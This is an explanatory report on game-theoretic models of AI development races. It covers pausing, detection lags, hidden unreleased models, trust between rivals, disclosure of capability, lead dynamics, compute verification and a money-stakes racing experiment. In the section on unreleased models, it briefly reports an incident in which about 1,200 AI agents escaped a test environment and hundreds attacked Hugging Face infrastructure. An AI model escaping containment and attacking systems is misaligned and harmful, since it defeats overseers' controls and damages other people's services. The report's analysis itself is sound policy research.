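
A firm risks less by pausing if it can restart later. In the example with γ = 1, a firm that stops for good at level 1 has an expected payoff of 1.9 if its rival then plays its best response. If the firm could restart, it would do so as soon as it saw the rival continue, and would lose almost nothing from the pause.

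The option to restart could also keep both firms paused at 1.0, where each expects 5.3. As with pacing, neither firm would gain by breaking the pause if its rival could resume at once. Both would then race to the ceiling, where each expects only 3.6.

A permanent stop is more convincing than one that can be reversed. At the ceiling, B stops because it knows A will never move again. If A could restart, B might carry on because it expected A to come back, and A might come back because B had carried on. The backward argument would then have no last firm to start from. This is why racing and pacing can both be equilibria in Fudenberg and Koh's model with adjustable speed. They leave restarting in the stopping game to future work.

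Staggered stopping would be especially hard to sustain if firms could restart development. Fudenberg and Koh suggest thinking of the disaster as something that happens if the frontier crosses an unknown threshold. Then any level the leader has passed safely is safe for the follower too. A firm that had stopped at 3.9 while its rival went on to 4.2 could catch up without adding any danger, and the rival would lose the lead it had taken risks to gain.

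According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause from its safety policy in February 2026, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". By September the company had paused some training anyway. A short pause is a much smaller sacrifice than a promise to stay stopped while others advance, which may help explain both decisions. But the pauses at both companies followed security problems with AI agents, which gave each a reason to halt some work whatever its rivals did. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that either company expected the other to follow.

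## What each developer can see and believe about the other

A developer that slows down usually hopes its rival will follow, but the rival can respond only to what it sees. Developers may learn late that a rival has stopped, cannot inspect its unreleased models, and may doubt that it would ever stop. They can also misjudge how far ahead or behind the rival is. These gaps affect a race in different ways, and closing them does not always make the race safer.

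### A stop that the rival notices late

In *Racing to Ruin*, neither firm takes the technology past a ceiling if each sees immediately when the other stops for good. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. It detects the stop at a constant rate of ω per period, so the delay averages 1/ω periods. Until a firm detects a stop, it cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

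Suppose a firm's profit rises at rate α with its own technology and falls at rate β with its rival's. Let α be 0.5, β be 0.25, the discount rate *r* be 0.1 and the hazard λ be constant at 1 per period. Because λ is greater than α, each firm would stop at once if it knew the other had stopped. The values below are multiples of a firm's current profit.

If both firms race forever, profits grow at 0.25 while discounting and the hazard subtract 1.1, so racing is worth 1/0.85, or 1.18.

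If A stops first, its profit shrinks at rate β until B notices, and the danger continues because B is still developing. When B notices, it stops too. The danger then ends, and A's future profits are worth 1/*r*, or 10 times their level at that moment. Stopping first is therefore worth

(1 + ω/r) / (r + λ + β + ω).

This equals the value of racing when

ω = rα / (λ − α + β),

which is 1/15 here. If the mean lag is longer than 15 periods, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium. Stopping together can still be an equilibrium too. If the lag is shorter than 15 periods, a firm would always gain by stopping against a rival that races until it hears news, so every equilibrium ends the race.

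Fifteen periods is a surprisingly long limit, since A would have only a one-in-16 chance of avoiding disaster until B noticed. A accepts that risk because a safe market is worth 10 and racing is worth only 1.18. If the discount rate were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the limit would fall to three periods. A higher hazard or stronger rivalry makes firms tolerate a longer lag, because both reduce the value of racing more than they reduce the value of stopping.

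Even with fast detection, each firm would rather stop second, because it gains an advantage by continuing until it learns that its rival has stopped. With these numbers and a short lag, the gain from stopping second rather than first is about 7.5 times the mean lag. But while neither stops, each loses value at a rate of 7.5 per period. A firm that waits one mean lag therefore loses about as much as it could gain by outlasting its rival, so firms overshoot the ceiling by something on the order of the mean lag.

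The general theorem gives a looser guarantee. For these numbers, it limits the expected overshoot only when the mean lag is below about 0.05 periods, and at a mean lag of 0.01 the limit is 0.18. Even a small overshoot can be dangerous. In the earlier example, the hazard at the ceiling of 3.5 is 0.8, so every tenth of a period beyond it adds about an 8 percent risk of disaster.

### Models that rivals cannot see

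In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume a fixed lag, L, between building a capability and releasing it. Until release, the capability earns no profit, creates no danger and stays hidden from the rival.

In the earlier pacing example, α is 2, β is 1, *r* is 3, safety advances at speed *g* = 0.5, and the hazard is 0.9 whenever the released frontier is ahead of safety. Pacing is worth 0.400. If A secretly starts racing while B paces, A's faster progress reaches the market after L periods, and B sees it. B then starts racing too, but its own faster progress takes another L periods to reach the market.

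Count time from A's first accelerated release. For L periods, A's profit grows at α − β*g*, or 1.5, while discounting and the hazard subtract 3.9, so the expected present value of its profit stream shrinks at 2.4. After that, both firms' released technology advances at full speed, A's profit grows at 1, and the stream shrinks at 2.9. Breaking the pace is therefore worth

(1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9.

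With no lag, this is 0.345, the value of racing together. As the lag grows, it rises towards 0.417, the value of racing against a rival that never reacts. Pacing holds as long as the breach is worth no more than 0.400. Writing *x* for e^(−2.4L), the limit is where

(1 − x)/2.4 + x/2.9 = 0.4,

so *x* is 0.232 and

L = −ln(0.232)/2.4 ≈ 0.61.

If a period is ten years, that limit is about six years. At that limit, a firm that broke the pace would have a lead of about three years of full-speed work by the time its rival noticed.

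The limit depends heavily on the hazard.

| Hazard | Longest deployment lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 11 months |
| 0.7 | 24 months |
| 0.8 | 42 months |
| 0.9 | 73 months |
| 1 or more | Any |

Racing together remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag, so shortening the lag makes pacing possible without ensuring that it happens.

The assumption that unreleased models are harmless is doubtful. Holland & Knight describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 95 percent of the agents ran an internal OpenAI research model.

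Danger from internal models could discourage secret racing. If the hazard of 0.9 began as soon as A's internal technology got ahead of safety, A would run the risk for L periods before it earned anything extra. In the example, racing in secret would then be worth no more than 0.345 at any lag, compared with 0.400 from pacing. Secret racing is most tempting to developers who think their unreleased models are safe.

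### A rival that may never stop

A rival might never stop, either because it dismisses the danger or because its government insists that it keep going. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm has probability *p* of being willing to stop and otherwise never stops. Neither firm knows whether the other is willing. I will call *p* the level of trust.

With the numbers used for the detection lag, racing forever is worth 1.18 to a firm. Stopping while its rival never does is worth 0.74, which is 0.44 less. Whether a firm should risk that loss depends on how the firms try to stop.

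They might stop together at a date that both expect. Each is then tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other really stopped. Against a rival that has stopped, this is worth

W = (1 + ω/r) / (r + λ − α + ω),

compared with 10 for stopping on time. A firm stops on time only if

p(10 − W) ≥ (1 − p) × 0.44.

Alternatively, one firm might stop first and hope that the other follows when it hears the news. If S is the value of stopping first against a willing rival, this pays when

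p(S − 1.18) ≥ (1 − p) × 0.44.

When the mean lag is two periods, W is 5.5 and S is 3.2. Stopping together then requires trust of at least 8.7 percent, and stopping first requires at least 17.4 percent.

| Mean lag, in periods | Low trust: every equilibrium races forever | Middle: stopping and racing are both equilibria | High trust: willing firms are likely to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Below 6.9% | 6.9% to 30.1% | Above 30.1% |
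| 2 | Below 8.7% | 8.7% to 17.4% | Above 17.4% |
| 1 | Below 11.1% | None | Above 11.1% |
| 0.5 | Below 7.9% | None | Above 7.9% |

In the low region, two firms that are both willing to stop will still race until disaster strikes, because neither trusts the other enough. In the high region, Fudenberg and Koh show that the chance of two willing firms racing forever is at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds. If the mean lag is two periods and trust is 50 percent, that chance is at most 4.4 percent.

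Faster detection can first discourage stopping and then encourage it. If trust is 8.3 percent and the mean detection lag is four periods, stopping together is an equilibrium. Once the lag falls below about 2.3 periods, a firm loses so little by waiting to confirm its rival's stop that neither will stop on time, and both race in every equilibrium. Below about 0.56 periods, a willing rival responds so quickly that stopping first is worthwhile. In this example, the reversal happens only when trust is between about 7 and 12 percent.

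These percentages are low because a safe market is worth more than eight times as much as racing. They are not estimates of how much trust real companies would need.

### How close the rival is

A developer may also be unsure of its position in the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) compares cases where teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Each of two teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the higher capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, where *e* measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to both. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than reducing safety does.

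If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose the same safety level *s* and each wins half the time. Reducing safety by a small ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The reduction also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when *se*/μ equals one half, so both teams choose *s* = μ/(2*e*).

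If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses safety of *x*/(1 + *e*). Weaker teams take more risks because they are less likely to win otherwise.

If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the other team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It gains nothing by doing so if *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, its payoff from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose safety as high as Δ/*e* without giving the other team a reason to overtake it. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

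Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risks.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety, up to 1 | Chance of disaster | Applies when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | μ/(2e) | 1 − μ/(2e) | μ is below 2e |
| Their own only | x/(1 + e) | 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)) | μ is below 1 + e |
| Both | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(3e) | μ is below e |

Above these limits, the chance of disaster is zero when teams know neither capability, (1 + *e*)²/(3μ²) when they know only their own, and *e*/μ − *e*²/(3μ²) when they know both. Which of the last two is larger depends on *e* and μ.

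| Enmity, *e* | Capability range, μ | Know neither | Know their own | Know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

In every row, the race is safest when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. Whether it is safer to publish both capabilities or keep them private depends on enmity and on how much skill matters. Private capabilities are dangerous when both teams are weak, because a weak team then wins, while public capabilities are dangerous when the teams are closely matched. When capabilities vary widely, two weak teams are much rarer than two closely matched ones, so keeping capabilities private is safer.

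In this model, the smallest lead wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Performance is again capability minus safety, but A now wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(A's performance − B's performance))),

where *e* is the base of natural logarithms, as in the earlier logistic formulas. The parameter *m* measures decisiveness, meaning how reliably better performance wins. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners buys a larger increase in the chance of winning.

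The race is still at least as safe when neither developer knows even its own capability as when each knows only its own. Publishing both capabilities is safer than keeping them private unless the race is highly decisive. In a simulation with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, privacy becomes safer when *m* rises above about 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. When luck matters more and capabilities are public, two close rivals gain less by cutting corners, so both become more careful. When capabilities are private, weak developers respond less and continue to take risks.

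The Cold War illustrates each danger. In 1957, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own. By 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Public information had a similar effect in the space race. The United States learned that it was behind but close when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and it launched its own four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

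In some races, the loser's work can also contribute to a disaster. If overall safety is the average of the two developers' safety levels, each benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer. Suppose that neither knows its capability, μ and enmity are both 1, and the better performer always wins. Safety then falls from 50 percent when only the winner's safety counts to 25 percent when both developers' safety counts equally. The earlier case differs because the second racer added to the total harm, which discouraged racing.

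### Ability and conduct

Armstrong and colleagues find that information can increase danger, while Fudenberg and Koh find that quick detection usually supports restraint. The two results concern different information. A developer that knows how close its rival is can judge how much it could gain by cutting corners, whereas one that quickly learns what its rival is doing can respond before the rival gains much.

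Whether two equally capable teams with maximum enmity take precautions can depend on whether they can see and match each other's. If they know they are equal but choose their safety levels once, without seeing each other's choice, either can win by going slightly below the other's level. Both therefore end up with no precautions and an expected payoff of zero. If each can instead see the other's precautions and match any cut before the race ends, a cut adds danger without giving a lead. Both can then keep full safety, and each expects a payoff of one half.

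Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, point out that information helps rivals enforce agreements in a race that continues over time, but not in a one-time choice. They add that the harm from information in *Racing to the Precipice* depends on teams knowing exactly how to outdo each other, which seems unlikely while nobody knows what transformative AI requires.

They also show that restraint can last even when monitoring is poor. In their model, a lagging state gives up research and the leader shares some of its discoveries in return. Even if the lagging state could do research in secret, it may have no reason to when the final breakthrough is far away, or when an accident would be harmful and would expose the breach. In another version, the lagging state cannot see the leader's discoveries. The leader then shares one at fixed intervals, and the deal ends if it misses a delivery.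 The deal can therefore end because the leader was unlucky in its research, even if it did not cheat.

Ability and conduct can't always be observed separately. A firm can infer from a rival's latest model both how capable the rival is and how fast it has been working. The pacing strategy also requires each firm to know whether it is ahead, behind or level, so hiding every sign of relative position would make pacing difficult, even if it removed one temptation to cut corners.

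### Disclosure and verification

The models support quick, reliable disclosure of how fast a company is developing AI, but they give reason for more caution about publishing exactly how close competitors are to a decisive breakthrough. Public releases already reveal a good deal about ability, but as of late 2026 less is known about what happens inside companies before release.

As Holland & Knight explain, the first step in Amodei's pacing proposal is to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, with ongoing access similar to an employee's. Fudenberg and Koh point out that such evaluators could reduce or remove the lag before rivals learn of a company's internal progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026. An evaluator could also confirm that a company had kept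 to an agreed speed without publishing how its unreleased models compare with a rival's.

Computing records are another way to observe a developer's conduct. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI research needs such checks, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on unmonitored computers.

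Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how this could work. Companies would log details of each job, such as its purpose, model and hours of chip time. In their example, capabilities research takes 66 percent of a company's computing without pacing and 20 percent with it. They consider basic logging too easy to cheat, but estimate that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing, a company reporting 20 percent could be using 26 percent. That would be a substantial breach, though much smaller than a return to 66 percent.

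The timing of reports matters too. If companies reported every quarter and auditors took another month, rivals would learn of a change made halfway through a quarter about two and a half months later. That delay is short compared with most of the deployment lags in the table above, but those limits assume ten-year periods and a particular hazard.

Rules that only delay releases could make hidden progress a bigger problem. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that American regulation seems to be heading towards longer testing before release, which would not slow capability growth. In the worked example, at a hazard of 0.6, pacing holds only if the deployment lag is at most 11 months. A rule that raised the lag from eight months to 14 would make pacing unsustainable unless companies also disclosed their internal progress.

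Current commitments are weak. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, says they should have controls and audits but does not legally require them. Their only firm commitment is to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Even if the audits go ahead, checking a company's internal controls would not necessarily show its rivals how fast it is developing AI.

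Verification between countries is at an earlier stage. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, reports that a small group of engineers is developing technology to verify what happens in data centres. IFP, a think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The trust model suggests that the speed of detection will matter. If each side thinks the other will probably never stop, moderately fast detection may only encourage both to wait for proof that the other has stopped, while very fast detection could make it worthwhile for one to stop first.

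## Leads that grow and leads that shrink

How a developer responds to its rival often depends on how far ahead or behind it is. A lead can grow if the leader uses its better AI to speed up its own research, and it can shrink if the follower copies what already works. Over time, the lead may level off, disappear or keep growing.

### An equation for the gap

Let G be A's lead over B, in points on some scale of capability, and suppose it changes at the yearly rate

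dG/dt = m + (a − σ − δ)G.

Here *m* is the extra progress A makes each year because it has more money and computing power. The speed-up, *a*, is the extra yearly progress that each point of capability brings, because better AI does better research. Diminishing returns, σ, take some of that away, since each point is harder to gain than the one before. Finally, δ is the rate at which B closes the gap by imitation. Writing *k* for *a* − σ − δ, the lead after *t* years is

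G(t) = (G₀ + m/k)e^(kt) − m/k,

where G₀ is the lead at the start.

Suppose *m* is 2, *a* is 0.5, σ is 0.2 and δ is 0.7, so *k* is −0.4. The lead then moves towards 5 points from any starting size, so the gap is stable but B never catches up. A lead of 10 falls to 7.2 after two years, and the excess over 5 halves every 21 months.

If imitation is weaker, with δ at only 0.1, *k* is 0.2. A lead of 10 points then grows to 20 after two years and 44 after five. A bigger budget might let B catch up, but only if the lead is still small. If *m* is −2, for example, the tipping point is a lead of 10, which stays constant. A lead of 11 keeps growing, while a lead of 9 shrinks until B overtakes A after about 11 years.

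A lead can grow in points while staying the same in time. If B follows the same accelerating path as A six months later, without copying anything, the gap in points widens but B stays six months behind.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the opposing effects of *a* and σ within a single development process. In the model, stronger AI raises research productivity after a delay, and only to the extent that the developer can evaluate and use its contributions. In a simple version with the numbers above, a six-month delay before *a* takes effect cuts the growth rate from 30 to 24 percent a year. The delay cannot turn growth into decline, because the direction of change depends only on whether *a* is larger than σ.

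*Agreements Have a Clock* concentrates on imitation. In its illustrative scenario, the follower is six months behind and closes about 11 percent of the gap each month by imitation, which supplies 81 percent of its progress at first. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to draw level, because there is less left to copy as it gets closer. With constant speeds, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + u)/δ,

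where *u* is the follower's progress from imitation divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts. A follower that copies nothing catches up in exactly the time it was behind.

A leader that slows down keeps its lead as long as it progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the scenario, this takes less than 1 percent of the leader's computing power, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If both developers pause, their capabilities stay fixed but their computing power keeps growing. The time the follower would need to close the gap by secretly resuming therefore falls from 12 months to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

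### How the gap changes effort

The equation has fixed budgets, but a developer may work harder or give up as the gap changes. Economists have studied this through patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery gets the patent.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that a tiny head start can be enough to end a race. Suppose the prize would cover one firm's research costs but not both firms' costs. If each firm can see how much research the other has done, and the follower has no way to overtake, the follower quits at once. It quits because both firms know the leader would be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile whatever its rival does.

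Rivalry returns if the follower can overtake, either through a lucky breakthrough or because the leader sees the follower's progress only after a delay. In the version with a delay, each firm knows what its rival had done by the end of the previous period. Suppose the prize is worth 10, and a firm can go slowly, taking one step at a cost of 1, or hurry, taking two steps at a cost of 3. If both firms are one step from the finish, both hurry. If the leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two, the follower quits with 60 percent probability and otherwise hurries, while the leader goes slowly 60 percent of the time. If the follower is three steps from the finish, it quits and the leader goes slowly. As the delay shrinks to nothing, the follower quits however small the lead.

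*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) gives a similar result for a race without uncertainty. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects its behaviour only in the first stage, if at all.

When progress is uncertain, a follower may stay in the race but put in less effort. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) solves a tug-of-war model in which a firm wins by getting a fixed number of steps ahead. Both firms always know the gap, and more effort makes a firm's next step likely to come sooner. The table gives effort as a multiple of each firm's effort when they are level.

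| Lead, in steps | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Chance that the leader takes the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 89% |

Total effort is highest when the firms are level, but they rarely stay level. Whoever gets ahead will probably get further ahead, even without AI to speed up its research. *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) also finds that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows.

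It is less clear whether taking the lead makes a firm speed up. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, studied a two-stage race in which each firm immediately sees when the other completes the first stage. The leader has less competition, which encourages it to relax, but it is also nearer the prize, which encourages it to hurry. In most of their simulations where the follower stayed in the race, the leader sped up and the follower slowed down. If the follower caught up, both worked harder than before. AI that makes its developer's research more productive would presumably give the leader another reason to hurry.

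All of these races end, but *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models two firms that compete indefinitely. Both firms know the size of the gap between them, and the follower can catch up through its own research or by imitation. In the simplest case, the lead is never more than one step, so the leader stops doing research and the frontier advances only when the firms are level.

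The table shows an example in which the leader earns 1 per period, firms that are level earn 0.3 each, and a follower earns nothing. Research effort of *x* costs *x*²/2, and the discount rate is 0.1.

| Rate of catching up by imitation alone | Each firm's effort when level | Share of time spent level | Advances of the frontier per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 | 22% | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 31% | 0.52 |
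| 1 | 0.52 | 55% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 88% | 0.38 |

Easier copying makes a lead less valuable, so each firm works less hard to gain one. But it also brings the firms level more often, and they work hardest when they are level. A moderate amount of copying therefore speeds up progress at the frontier, while a lot of copying slows it down. A developer that shares its methods in the hope of calming a race could intensify it.

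These results all assume that firms can see the gap, at least after a delay. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) studies races in which each side's progress is private. AI developers are in between, since they see each other's releases but not each other's internal models. By the logic of the 1983 paper, hidden progress keeps followers in the race because they may get ahead before the leader can react. Full disclosure might persuade some followers to give up, which would reduce the rivalry but leave one developer in control.

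### When followers must catch up

Raman and colleagues give conditions under which performance gaps close completely. In their model, developers invest in every period, keep the capability they have already built, and consider only the current period's payoff. The first condition is that returns to investment fall towards zero as past investment accumulates. The second, for two developers competing on a single capability, is that the follower improves in each period by at least a fixed fraction β of the gap.

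No developer spends more in a period than a guaranteed win is worth, so as the returns on spending shrink toward zero, every developer's progress does too. The gap is at most the follower's improvement per period divided by β, so it also shrinks toward zero. If β is 0.2, the gap is at most 5 points when the follower improves by 1 point per period, and at most half a point when the follower improves by 0.1.

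AI that speeds up research threatens the first condition. If the follower still closes a fifth of the gap in each period but the leader keeps improving by 1 point per period, the gap settles at 5 points. If the leader's improvement grows by 10 percent per period, the gap eventually grows at the same rate, even though the follower still closes a fifth of it each period, which satisfies the second condition.

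A further proposition explains when the follower will improve enough. Its next unit of investment must still be productive, and more so when the gap is larger. The first dollar must cost almost nothing at the margin, and extra investment must not become expensive too quickly. The guaranteed catch-up rate is then

β = pµ/(M + pµ),

where µ measures how productive a follower's investment remains relative to its gap, M is the fastest rate at which the marginal cost of investment can rise, and *p* is the smallest amount that a point of capability can add to a developer's win rate.

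This guarantee weakens quickly as the largest possible gap grows, because a developer far behind wins few extra comparisons by improving a little. With the logistic comparison used earlier, µ = 1 and M = 0.42, β is 20 percent if the gap can be at most 2, and 1.6 percent if it can reach 5.

The guarantee can fail altogether if a follower has used up its productive investments, or if some of its spending doesn't improve the capability in which it lags. A minimum outlay, such as the cost of a large training run, also breaks the assumption that the first dollar is nearly free, and a follower may then prefer to spend nothing. Foresight can also lead a follower to stop spending. In patent races, followers quit when they expect the leader to stay ahead, but developers in Raman and colleagues' model never consider whether it will.

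### Evidence on both forces

The evidence on imitation is better than the evidence on AI-accelerated research. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of overall capability. Its earlier estimate was three months, or 7 points. The difference is too small to show whether the gap is growing.

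Other measures give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and estimated a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure may be closer to the real gap. On this measure, the gap was smallest around January 2025. According to industry analysts SemiAnalysis, the open model DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release.

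A short lag does not prove that followers depend on copying, because a developer doing all its own research could also stay four months behind. If the leader stopped, this independent developer would catch up in four months, whereas one that got 80 percent of its progress from imitation would take about eight. *Agreements Have a Clock* bases its high estimate of imitation on a 12-month catch-up time, which is a judgement taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement.

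A developer can copy a rival through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of the rival's model. This can shorten the lag behind released models, but it doesn't work on models the follower can't access. Published estimates of the lag don't separate distillation from other sources of progress, such as published research and hiring. They also leave out unreleased models, so the leaders' true advantage could be larger.

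On the leaderboard that Raman and colleagues studied, the field narrowed even more below tenth place. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the 20th-ranked model fell by 61 percent, and its lead over the 50th fell by 66 percent. Developers also tended to improve most in the categories where they lagged. These results are consistent with strong catch-up, though they do not rule out a widening lead inside one company.

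The speed-up from AI is harder to estimate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that weak self-improvement loops that still involve people are arguably already at work, but that researchers understand their dynamics poorly. Physical steps such as making better chips will slow these loops. METR's October assessment concerned the speed-up inside one company, Anthropic, but the lead depends on how much the speed-up differs between companies. If B can use A's released models for its own research, B gets much of the same help, and only A's unreleased models give A an advantage.

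### If one developer pulls away

Competition can pass the earlier test of stability even as the gap between the firms widens. In Vickers's tug-of-war, the slope of each firm's reaction curve at a given gap can be calculated from the efforts in the table. When the firms are level, both slopes are 0.25. When one firm leads by two steps, the follower's slope is about 0.03 and the leader's is 1.6. The product of the slopes falls from 0.06 to 0.04, so the firms' efforts settle easily, even though the lead tends to grow.

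The follower has little hope of winning, so it hardly responds to changes in the leader's speed, and its response curve flattens. If it quits, the curve is flat at zero. Before that point, inequality can still make responses steeper, as it does in the contest for market share, so a growing lead does not guarantee stability at every stage.

A leader whose rival no longer responds to its actions needs its own reasons to hold back. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, when the hazard is moderate, a leader that is far enough ahead keeps racing whatever the follower promises, so only outside pressure would slow it down. When the hazard is high, the leader would slow down even if the follower kept racing.

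A large lead can also make a developer more careful, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader hurries only to avoid being overtaken. The other model gives a different result because its leader hurries for the profits from further progress, which are still available when it is far ahead.

If a follower depends on copying the leader, the leader can also slow it by slowing down itself, even if the follower hasn't chosen to slow down. In the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. A 12-month pause for safety research reduces it to 27 percent if both take part, and to 29 percent if the leader pauses alone. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its development. If each country's programme stays dangerous until that country finishes, even a joint pause of 24 months leaves a 79 percent chance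 of catastrophe.

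## How strongly people, language models and companies respond to a rival

Whether two developers settle or escalate depends on how strongly each responds to the other, and most models assume the strength of that response. In the earlier example, two budgets settled when responsiveness was 0.6 and climbed when it was 1.1, so even a rough measurement would help. Researchers can measure responses most directly in games, where they control what the players see and earn. For real companies, they have to use leaderboards, budgets, release dates and published policies, all of which can change for reasons unrelated to a rival.

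### An AI race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han paired strangers online and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

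Players also earned a few points each round. Two Safe players got 1 each and two Unsafe players got 2 each. If only one was Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. At the end, a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned, while losers faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. At 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

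Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 and that their general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced.

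The missing difference between 60 and 90 percent is striking because the payoffs change so much. Suppose a player had to be either always Safe or always Unsafe. In a race of average length, it would expect these points:

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 |

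At both risk levels the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching its rival's choice. At 60 percent risk, a player should choose Safe only if it is more than about 68 percent confident that its rival will too. At 90 percent risk, 3 percent confidence is enough. Players who cared only about expected earnings and thought this through would therefore have been much safer at the higher risk. The people in the experiment were not, so best responses calculated from payoffs predicted their behavior poorly.

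The group with a maximum risk of 10 percent chose Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time. But the researchers added this group after seeing the other results and recruited its members months later. About 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. Some of the difference could therefore come from who took part.

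A rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice in an analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. When a player had chosen Safe in the previous round and was in an average position, an Unsafe last move by the rival multiplied the odds that the player would choose Unsafe by about 1.8 (an increase of about 0.6 in log-odds). That would turn a 50 percent chance into 65 percent.

If this association were causal, responsiveness would be about 0.15, meaning that a rival's switch from Safe to Unsafe would add 15 percentage points to the chance that the player also chooses Unsafe. The association is stronger after a player's own Unsafe choice, and responsiveness would then be about 0.23. Even at that level, multiplying the two players' responsiveness gives only 0.05, far below the value of 1 at which disturbances start to grow. One player's lapse would make the other somewhat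 less careful for a round or two, and the effect would then fade.

The estimate could be too high or too low. It comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers chose after their main predictions had failed, and they warn against reading it as causal because each choice depends on the whole history of the race. Their pre-registered statistical model gives every pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play, and in that model the estimate falls to 0.28 (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent response to the last move may therefore be a lasting difference between pairs. But two players who had pushed each other into Unsafe play early on would also have a high baseline, so the adjustment may remove some real influence.

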